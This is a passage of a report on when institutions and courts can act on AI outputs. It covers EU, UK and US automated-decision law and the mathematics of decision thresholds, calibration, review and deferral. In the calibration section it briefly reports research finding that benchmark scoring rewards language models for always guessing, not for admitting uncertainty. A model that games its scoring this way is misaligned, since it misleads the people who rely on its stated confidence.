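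The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). *Hearsay* rules generally stop a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it is true. Bellin would extend them to a witness's account of an AI system's output. The committee thinks hearsay rules fit poorly because their remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. But the rules already allow some statements without cross-examination, such as routine business records, when there is good reason to trust them.

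The committee is treating fabricated recordings separately, as a problem of authenticity. Under a working draft, a party that calls a video a deepfake would first need evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not genuine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, though that figure excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

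### Admitting an output and acting on it

Admitting an AI output as evidence only allows the judge or jury to consider it alongside the other evidence. The opposing side can challenge it, often after months of preparation, and the judge or jury weighs it before deciding. The tenant with ten days to answer has no similar check on her chatbot's draft.

A method with a low error rate can still produce an output that is probably wrong. Suppose police search a database of one million faces with a program that wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, it will also return about ten innocent people. Each match then has roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being right, before police consider any other evidence. Police would have good reason to check where all eleven people were at the time of the crime, but not to arrest any of them on the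 match alone. A judge might accept the program's validation study, but police also need to know how many people they searched.

People can reasonably act on output that no court would admit. A lawyer may use a chatbot's unsupported hint to look for a case, since a wrong hint wastes only a few minutes. Evidence rules also come too late to prevent some harm. If police arrest the wrong person on a facial match and prosecutors drop the case, no judge rules on whether the match was admissible.

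## Laws that apply to automated decisions in any sector

Data protection and AI laws apply to hospitals, banks and employers when software plays a large enough part in a decision about someone. These laws use different tests for how large that part must be.

A loan refusal shows how much the tests differ. Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 applications a month and recommends refusing 200. A clerk signs every decision, usually after a glance at the file, and follows the score in 990 cases. He refuses the applicant with high card balances and a recent loan, whose 9% chance of default is above the bank's 8% limit.

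| Law | When the law covers the output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The decision is "based solely on automated processing" | Applies since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | The technology serves to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Duties start in January 2027 |
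| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | The output is a "substantial factor" in the decision | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The use is on a high-risk list, unless the system does not materially influence the outcome | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

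The 99% figure alone doesn't show whether the clerk checks the score, since a perfect reviewer would also follow it 99% of the time if it were wrong in 1% of cases. His rate for refusals can also differ from his overall rate. If all ten of his overrides were of recommended refusals, he followed 190 of the 200, or 95%. If the model had recommended only 20 refusals, the same ten overrides would be half of them.

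### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right works as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

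Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data. If a hospital let a program report X-rays by itself, and the reports counted as decisions under Article 22, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

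Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign the refusal, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The authorities count human involvement only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies a score without any real influence on the result doesn't count. On this view, the clerk's quick signature leaves the refusal solely automated, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

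### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores it concerned. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders and other businesses.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

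If the CJEU had held that only the lender made a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to her under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have had to explain the decision but generally would not have had the information to do so. The CJEU wanted to close this gap, which would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

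It held that the score met all three conditions of Article 22:

1. The score was a *decision*, because the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. It was *based solely on automated processing*, because software produced it.
3. It *significantly affected* her, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

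When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and the score plays a "determining role" in whether it grants credit, calculating the score is itself an automated decision and is prohibited unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the relevant statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

This reasoning covers output that drives a human decision as well as output that makes the decision itself. The Court looked for human involvement in producing the score and found none. It considered the lender's later actions only as evidence of how much the score affected OQ. Approval by a bank employee therefore doesn't make the score less automated, and the bank falls outside the ruling only if the score no longer determines the result. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise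 concludes that the ruling applies even when bank staff take part, if they almost always follow the score.

The Court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might not count as a decision at a lender that weighs it against payslips and often lends to low scorers. The Court set no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score before it counts as a decision, so lenders that fall in between can't be sure whether the ruling applies to the scores they use.

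If the clerk's bank buys its scores from an agency, his case closely resembles SCHUFA, because a poor score leads to refusal at least 95% of the time. The answer is less certain if the bank built the model itself, because there is no gap in protection when the bank both makes the decision and knows how the model works. But the rest of the reasoning in SCHUFA still applies, and it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by doing the same calculation in-house.

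### What the person can learn about the score

Someone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release.

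The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. An agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could use it. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* notes that this can happen in closed proceedings.

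The Court suggested that an agency might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank's applicant could be told that her estimated chance of default would have been under the bank's limit either without the recent loan or with low card balances. This is more useful than a US refusal notice that names both factors but not their effect, and nobody has to work out which factor contributed more. But it doesn't show that the model's rating of her as a risk was correct.

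### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers do so by regulation.

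A clerk who only glances at the file is probably not meaningfully involved in the decision, especially if a score produced by profiling settles nearly every result. British courts may take the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after the UK had left the EU.

This question matters less now that Parliament has removed the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and kept strict limits mainly for those that use health data and other sensitive information. A bank can use a model to refuse ordinary loan applications if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Banks therefore have less reason to add a token human signature, but a wrong refusal gets no human check unless the applicant contests it.

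### California's test of replacing human judgement

California and Colorado both bring new rules on automated decisions into effect on 1 January 2027, with what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds". California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human judgement when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

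- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules on Implicit Bias Risks* concludes that businesses cannot avoid the rules with nominal human review. A clerk who reads little beyond the score fails the second condition, so the rules would cover the model. If he also analysed the applicant's bank statements, the rules would not cover the same model, even if he still agreed with it 99% of the time. His bank might still have trouble under SCHUFA, where the CJEU relied on how often a poor score led to refusal. California's test better separates a careless reviewer from a careful one with an accurate model, but to apply it a regulator needs to know what the reviewer read.

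The rules require businesses to notify people, explain the system's logic and let them opt out, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). In many cases a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out.

Few borrowers or patients will benefit. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. The bank's refusal would usually be exempt, no matter how little the clerk did. The law has a similar exemption for most medical records.

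### What became of Colorado's "substantial factor"

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered systems that made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in them, meaning their output assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. The clerk's score would have qualified. The law required impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

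Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the impact assessments and applies when an output "materially influences" a decision. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring someone or recommending a result. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that this threshold is much lower than California's.

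The state still had to define when a factor is trivial. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two alternative standards. Both presume material influence if the decision-maker sees a score about the person before or while deciding and the outcome agrees with the score. The clerk's refusal meets both conditions, so the bank would have to rebut the presumption.

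| | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| When a factor is trivial | Its impact is trifling or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| Can it be trivial because other factors mattered more? | No, not for that reason alone | Yes, if they mattered significantly more |
| Example of evidence for the bank | The clerk recorded his own judgement before he saw the score | The clerk analysed other substantial information that supports the result |

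The second standard uses the repealed law's phrase "substantial factor" in a narrower sense. The bank with the hurried clerk would fail both standards. If the clerk read the bank statements after seeing the score, the bank might meet the second standard but would have more trouble meeting the first. The first is the stronger test because a judgement the clerk recorded before seeing the score cannot have been influenced by it.

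AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, disagrees. It wrote that fixed policy rules often determine credit decisions, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a credit score below a minimum, and it wants such rules to count as independent factors. That is reasonable for bankruptcy, which is a fact about the applicant. A minimum score is different if a model produced the score, because the rule then turns the model's output into a refusal.

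The department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It told businesses that enforcement would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the state, and asked for at least a year to comply.

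Within 30 days, a refused applicant must receive a notice that plainly describes the decision and the score's role in it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the notice to describe the role of any human reviewer, so the bank would have to tell her accurately what its clerk did.

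She can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the bank must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The original clerk's habits would not meet this standard. But the law requires this review only after a refusal and on request, and it sets no comparable condition on the first decision.

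The law also has large gaps. It exempts most healthcare providers, medical devices under FDA oversight, and insurers that already follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms. It no longer covers legal services, which the 2024 law did, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. Tools that only summarise information for human review are exempt too. A language model could summarise the applicant's bank statements without producing a score, but leave out her second income and so lead the clerk to refuse her.

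The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* already had better terms for the clerk's role. They distinguish "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing, which correspond closely, in that order, to deciding, driving and advising. Processing is "human involved" if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result, and "human reviewed" if a person looks at the output but doesn't meet that standard. The clerk's work is "human reviewed". The Colorado Privacy Act, which the rules implement, exempts most banks.

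### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The laws above mostly give rights to the person affected. The EU AI Act of 2024 also regulates the system itself. It requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

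- **Medicine:** AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must certify. This includes most diagnostic software. Emergency triage of patients is on the Act's list.
- **Credit:** The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.
- **Insurance:** It includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance.
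- **Courts:** It includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution.

The list does not include investment advice or software that lawyers use to advise their clients. The Commission's pending reform of medical device law would stop most of the Act's requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

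To be exempt, a system on the list must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also do one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or preparing for an assessment. The exemption could cover a program that corrects the style of a judge's finished ruling, but not one that proposes the ruling.

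The maker assesses whether its system is exempt based on the intended use, but it may not know whether a busy judge will adopt whatever a "preparatory" summary suggests. Systems that profile people are never exempt. Credit scoring is profiling, so the clerk's model is high-risk no matter how carefully he reviews its output.

The Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The bank must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each file and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could train the clerk and give him an override button, and he might go on signing as before. Experiments with professionals have tested whether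 such oversight works.

The Act is much more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act requires no equivalent check on individual loan refusals or diagnoses.

People also gain a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights and has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so the bank's applicant could use it even if the clerk had studied her file for an hour. It applies only where other EU law gives no such right. A patient cannot use it if a program misreads her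 scan, because diagnostic software is high-risk as a certified product and is not on the list.

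## The mathematics of acting on, reviewing or withholding an output

The EU AI Act requires accuracy and oversight but sets no numerical level for either. The right levels depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often the system errs and how well reviewers correct its errors. An institution that can estimate these can work out when to act on an output, have someone check it or withhold it.

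### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an output is right. Let *A* be the harm of acting on it when it is wrong, and *W* the harm of waiting when it is right. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and waiting has an expected harm of *pW*. Acting is at least as good when (1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *pW*, which rearranges to:

*p* ≥ *A*/(*A* + *W*)

If wrongly acting is nine times as harmful as wrongly waiting (*A* = 9, *W* = 1), the threshold is 0.9. At *p* = 0.95, the expected harm is 0.45 from acting and 0.95 from waiting. At *p* = 0.8, it is 1.8 from acting and 0.8 from waiting. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *A* to *W*, so we can set it by comparing the two harms, without assigning an absolute value to either.

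Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* They asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. This threshold varies widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. If leaving malaria untreated is 19 times as harmful as treating someone who doesn't have it, the threshold is 5%.

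The bank that refuses anyone with more than an 8% chance of default is also using a threshold. It lends when the chance of repayment is at least 92%, which is correct if a default costs it 11.5 times what it earns from a repaid loan. But this counts only the bank's losses. If wrongly refusing an applicant also harms her by half as much as it costs the bank, *W* rises from 1 to 1.5, the limit rises to about 11.5%, and the applicant with a 9% chance of default gets her loan. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count, so a regulator that wants to protect applicants has to ask how the bank chose *A* and *W*.

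### Why the threshold needs calibrated confidence

The rule requires the true probability that an output is right, but a system can supply only its own confidence. *Calibration* is the match between the two. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs with a stated confidence of 95%, and *A* is still 9 and *W* is still 1. If the system is calibrated, 50 outputs are wrong, so acting on all of them does 450 units of harm and waiting would do 950. If only 80% are right, an institution that follows the rule still acts on all of them and does 1,800 units of harm, more than twice the 800 it would do by waiting.

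Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. Its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones, and a threshold of 0.9 would withhold them all. Researchers therefore measure two properties:

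- *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into groups with similar confidence.
- *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model's probability estimates can be badly calibrated and still rank problems fairly well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly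 use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but taken literally, they implied about 54 solutions.

### How well calibrated language models are

Language models are usually overconfident, and more so on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. On easy tests, most models were underconfident. On the hardest version of a task of predicting a person's age at death to within a year, the models' confidence was 34%, but their accuracy was below 10%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than others on that task, with an average error of 0.037 against 0.150.

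*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions each. Calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth on calibration. The average error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital that checks only overall calibration could use a confidence threshold that fails in one department.

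Newer models are not reliably better at judging how confident to be. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and scored each model on the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best. Five models did worse than someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25% confidence, and one of the most recent models did worst.

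The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. A bank that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the same confidence threshold would let through far more errors.

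Training is partly responsible. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points against 1 for a right answer, the same ratio as in the example above. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an early attempt to train models this way did not make them behave differently at different targets, and proposes a method meant to fix that. A different training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

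Buyers can't look up how well a model is calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed developers' reports on major models released since GPT-4 and found no calibration measurements in any of them. An institution therefore has to measure calibration on its own cases. If outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, it can treat them as 80% likely to be right. This correction holds only while the model and the mix of cases stay the same.

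### When review reduces errors

A reviewer removes some errors and adds others. If a system produces *N* outputs with an error rate of *e*, and the reviewer has a catch rate of *c* and a false-override rate of *f*, the number of errors after review is:

*N*[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

If 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, there are 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them fixes 120 and leaves 80. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 294 errors. Review then increases the total from 200 errors to 374, even though the reviewer caught most of the original ones.

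Review reduces errors only if (1 − *e*)*f* is less than *ec*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If the system's error rate is 2% and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, *f* must be below about 1.2%. Equivalently, *e* must exceed *f*/(*c* + *f*). A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs therefore reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above about 4.8%, and adds errors if it is lower.

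| Errors per 10,000 before review | After review with 3% false overrides | After review with 1% false overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 139 |
| 200 | 374 | 178 |
| 500 | 485 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 670 | 490 |

Counting errors this way weights them all equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. Suppose an uncaught error means wrongly acting, with a harm of 9 units, and a false override means wrongly waiting, with a harm of 1. Without review, the 200 errors cause 1,800 units of harm. With review, the 80 remaining errors cause 720 and the 294 false overrides cause 294, for a total of 1,014. Review nearly doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by 44%. In this example, review is worthwhile if an uncaught error is at least 2.45 times as harmful as a false override. That is plausible for a radiologist who catches missed tumours but orders some needless follow-up scans, and less plausible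 for a clerk who approves bad loans that the model correctly refused.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer replaces each error they catch with the right answer, that their time costs nothing, and that both rates stay fixed. Experiments with professionals have measured catch rates under particular conditions, but in practice the rates change, and one measured in a quiet laboratory may not hold in a busy clinic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of output persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity.

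*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes the time spent on review in a model where each extra minute of checking raises the chance of finding an error by less than the minute before. If finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later, checking saves time only when the system's error rate is above about 0.85%. At a 2% error rate, the best policy is to check each output for a little over four minutes, which catches about 58% of errors. The model leaves out false overrides, which would raise the break-even error rate.

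In his model, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking as the system improves, and the share of outputs that go out wrong stays at 0.85% until checking stops altogether. Improving the system therefore saves time long before it reduces errors. Making outputs easier to check, for example by linking each claim to its source, reduces errors sooner.

Catch rates also depend on how accurate reviewers think the system is. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people, by giving them short financial briefs with nine figures to check. When told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, they checked seven fewer figures than when told the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. In his model, trusting a system ten times too much can cause nearly five times as much loss as trusting it ten times too little, so a reviewer who doesn't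 know the error rate should lean towards overestimating it.

### Deferring uncertain cases

A system can answer the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. This is called *deferral*, and it avoids much of the harm that reviewing every output can cause.

Suppose the system with 200 errors in 10,000 outputs handles the 8,000 cases it is most confident about without review, and gets 40 of them wrong. The other 2,000 contain the remaining 160 errors, a rate of 8%, which is above the reviewer's 4.8% break-even. The reviewer fixes 96 of these errors and wrongly changes about 55 correct outputs. The total falls to about 159 errors, compared with 200 with no review and 374 if every output is reviewed. The reviewer also has five times as long for each case as when reviewing everything in the same total time.

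This depends on how well the system ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right, not on calibration. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 2,000 deferred cases would contain only 40 errors, and review would raise the total number of errors to about 235. Small differences in ranking can greatly change how many reviewers are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

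Every deferral policy trades the share of cases answered against the error rate among them. A stricter cut-off lets fewer errors through but withholds more right answers, and requiring several conditions at once withholds even more. The best cut-off depends on *D*, the expected harm of passing a case to a person, including delay and the person's own mistakes. The system should answer alone only when the expected harm of acting, (1 − *p*)*A*, is no more than *D*. With *A* = 9 and *D* = 0.45, the threshold for acting rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If a backlog doubles *D* to 0.9, then at every level of confidence either acting or waiting does at least as well as deferring. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the point that limited expert capacity causes the harm of deferral to change from one moment to the next.

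Low confidence is not always a good reason to defer, because a person may find the same case even harder. If a program is 85% likely to be right about a blurred film and the radiologist only 70%, deferring makes an error more likely. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues developed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag extended in 2020, trains the system on records of both its own answers and experts' answers, so that it learns to hand over the cases where the expert is likely to do better.

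The training records describe particular experts at a particular time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover changes in experts' behaviour or availability. If a hospital trained its system on senior radiologists and later staffed the night shift with trainees, the system would defer the wrong films because it would still be choosing them based on the senior radiologists' performance.

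Even when people review the right cases, what they are shown affects how much they help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right. The gain was 5 points on the questions it got wrong, where human help was most needed, and that gain could have been chance.

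### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works for any model, even a poorly calibrated one.

A hospital could apply conformal prediction to its X-ray program using 999 films whose correct diagnosis is known. For each film, the hospital records a score for how unlikely the program rated the correct diagnosis, and it takes the 900th smallest score as the limit. For a new film, it keeps every diagnosis whose score is at or below the limit. If the new film comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the correct diagnosis has at least a 90% chance of being kept.

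This guarantee covers all films together, so the error rate can be higher among the films the program reports. Suppose the hospital lets the program report a film only when the set contains a single diagnosis, either "tumour" or "no tumour". Of 1,000 films, 600 get one diagnosis and 400 get both. A set with both always includes the correct diagnosis, so if 100 sets omit it, all 100 belong to the 600 reported films. The 90% guarantee still holds, but about 17% of the reports are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions about the data.

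For decisions about acting on an output, the more useful guarantee limits the error rate among the answers a system actually gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method that provides this guarantee. The method tries a series of confidence cut-offs on cases with known answers. For each cut-off, it counts the answers given and the errors among them, then calculates a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. It selects the cut-off that lets the system answer the most cases while keeping this limit below the user's target.

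For example, a cut-off that gives 5 errors in 500 answers has an observed error rate of 1%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.1%, so it would fail a 2% target. Trying several cut-offs requires a stricter limit for each, because one might pass by luck. If none passes, the result is that the target is unattainable. This is valuable because a hospital learns, before any patient is involved, that the system shouldn't answer alone.

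Both guarantees require new cases and the system itself to resemble those used in the test. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, showed that changing a model's settings can be enough to invalidate a conformal guarantee. They kept eight small language models and the questions the same, but changed how precisely the computer stored the models' numbers and a setting called temperature, which controls how sharply a model favours its top answer. Operators often change these to save memory or speed up a service. On one benchmark with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those in the test, but averaged 63.9% when they didn't, with a worst case of 50.8%. On other tasks and models the effect was small or went the other way, so nobody can assume that a standard correction would work. A hospital should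 treat a conformal guarantee as no longer valid whenever the vendor changes the model or its settings, or the hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients.

### How much testing a low error rate needs

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. If its true error rate is *q* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

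A run of 250 clean cases, the length of the review phase in Utah's prescription trial, therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year could make 1,200 errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if one contains an error. Even a good system may fail such a test. A system that averages one error in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without an error, while one that averages one in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

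The limit covers only errors that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a clean safety record to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the reviewers in a 250-case trial catch 60% of errors, finding none shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. The limit is also higher for small groups. If 25 of the 250 patients have failing kidneys, the limit for them is about 11%, even if reviewers catch every error.

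Treating an upper limit on the error rate as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious limit in a further calculation may backfire, and recommends combining the record with whatever else is known. Someone who began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of about 0.4% after 250 cases without an error. Lijo's break-even rate for checking, 0.85%, lies between this estimate and the 1.2% limit, so review could end if the decision were based on the estimate, but not if it were based on the limit. Using the estimate is reasonable where mistakes are easy to reverse. For prescriptions it is safer to use the limit, which in Lijo's example means continuing review until 352 outputs in a row have passed a full check.

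## Tests of AI answers alone, and of the public acting on them

An institution setting a threshold for acting on AI output needs error rates, and it will usually look first at *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Recent benchmarks for law, finance and medicine use open questions like those that clients and doctors ask. They measure the quality of an answer, but what a tenant or patient does after reading it is what helps or harms her. In a large experiment, ordinary people using AI models did much worse than the models did alone.

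### Legal and financial questions

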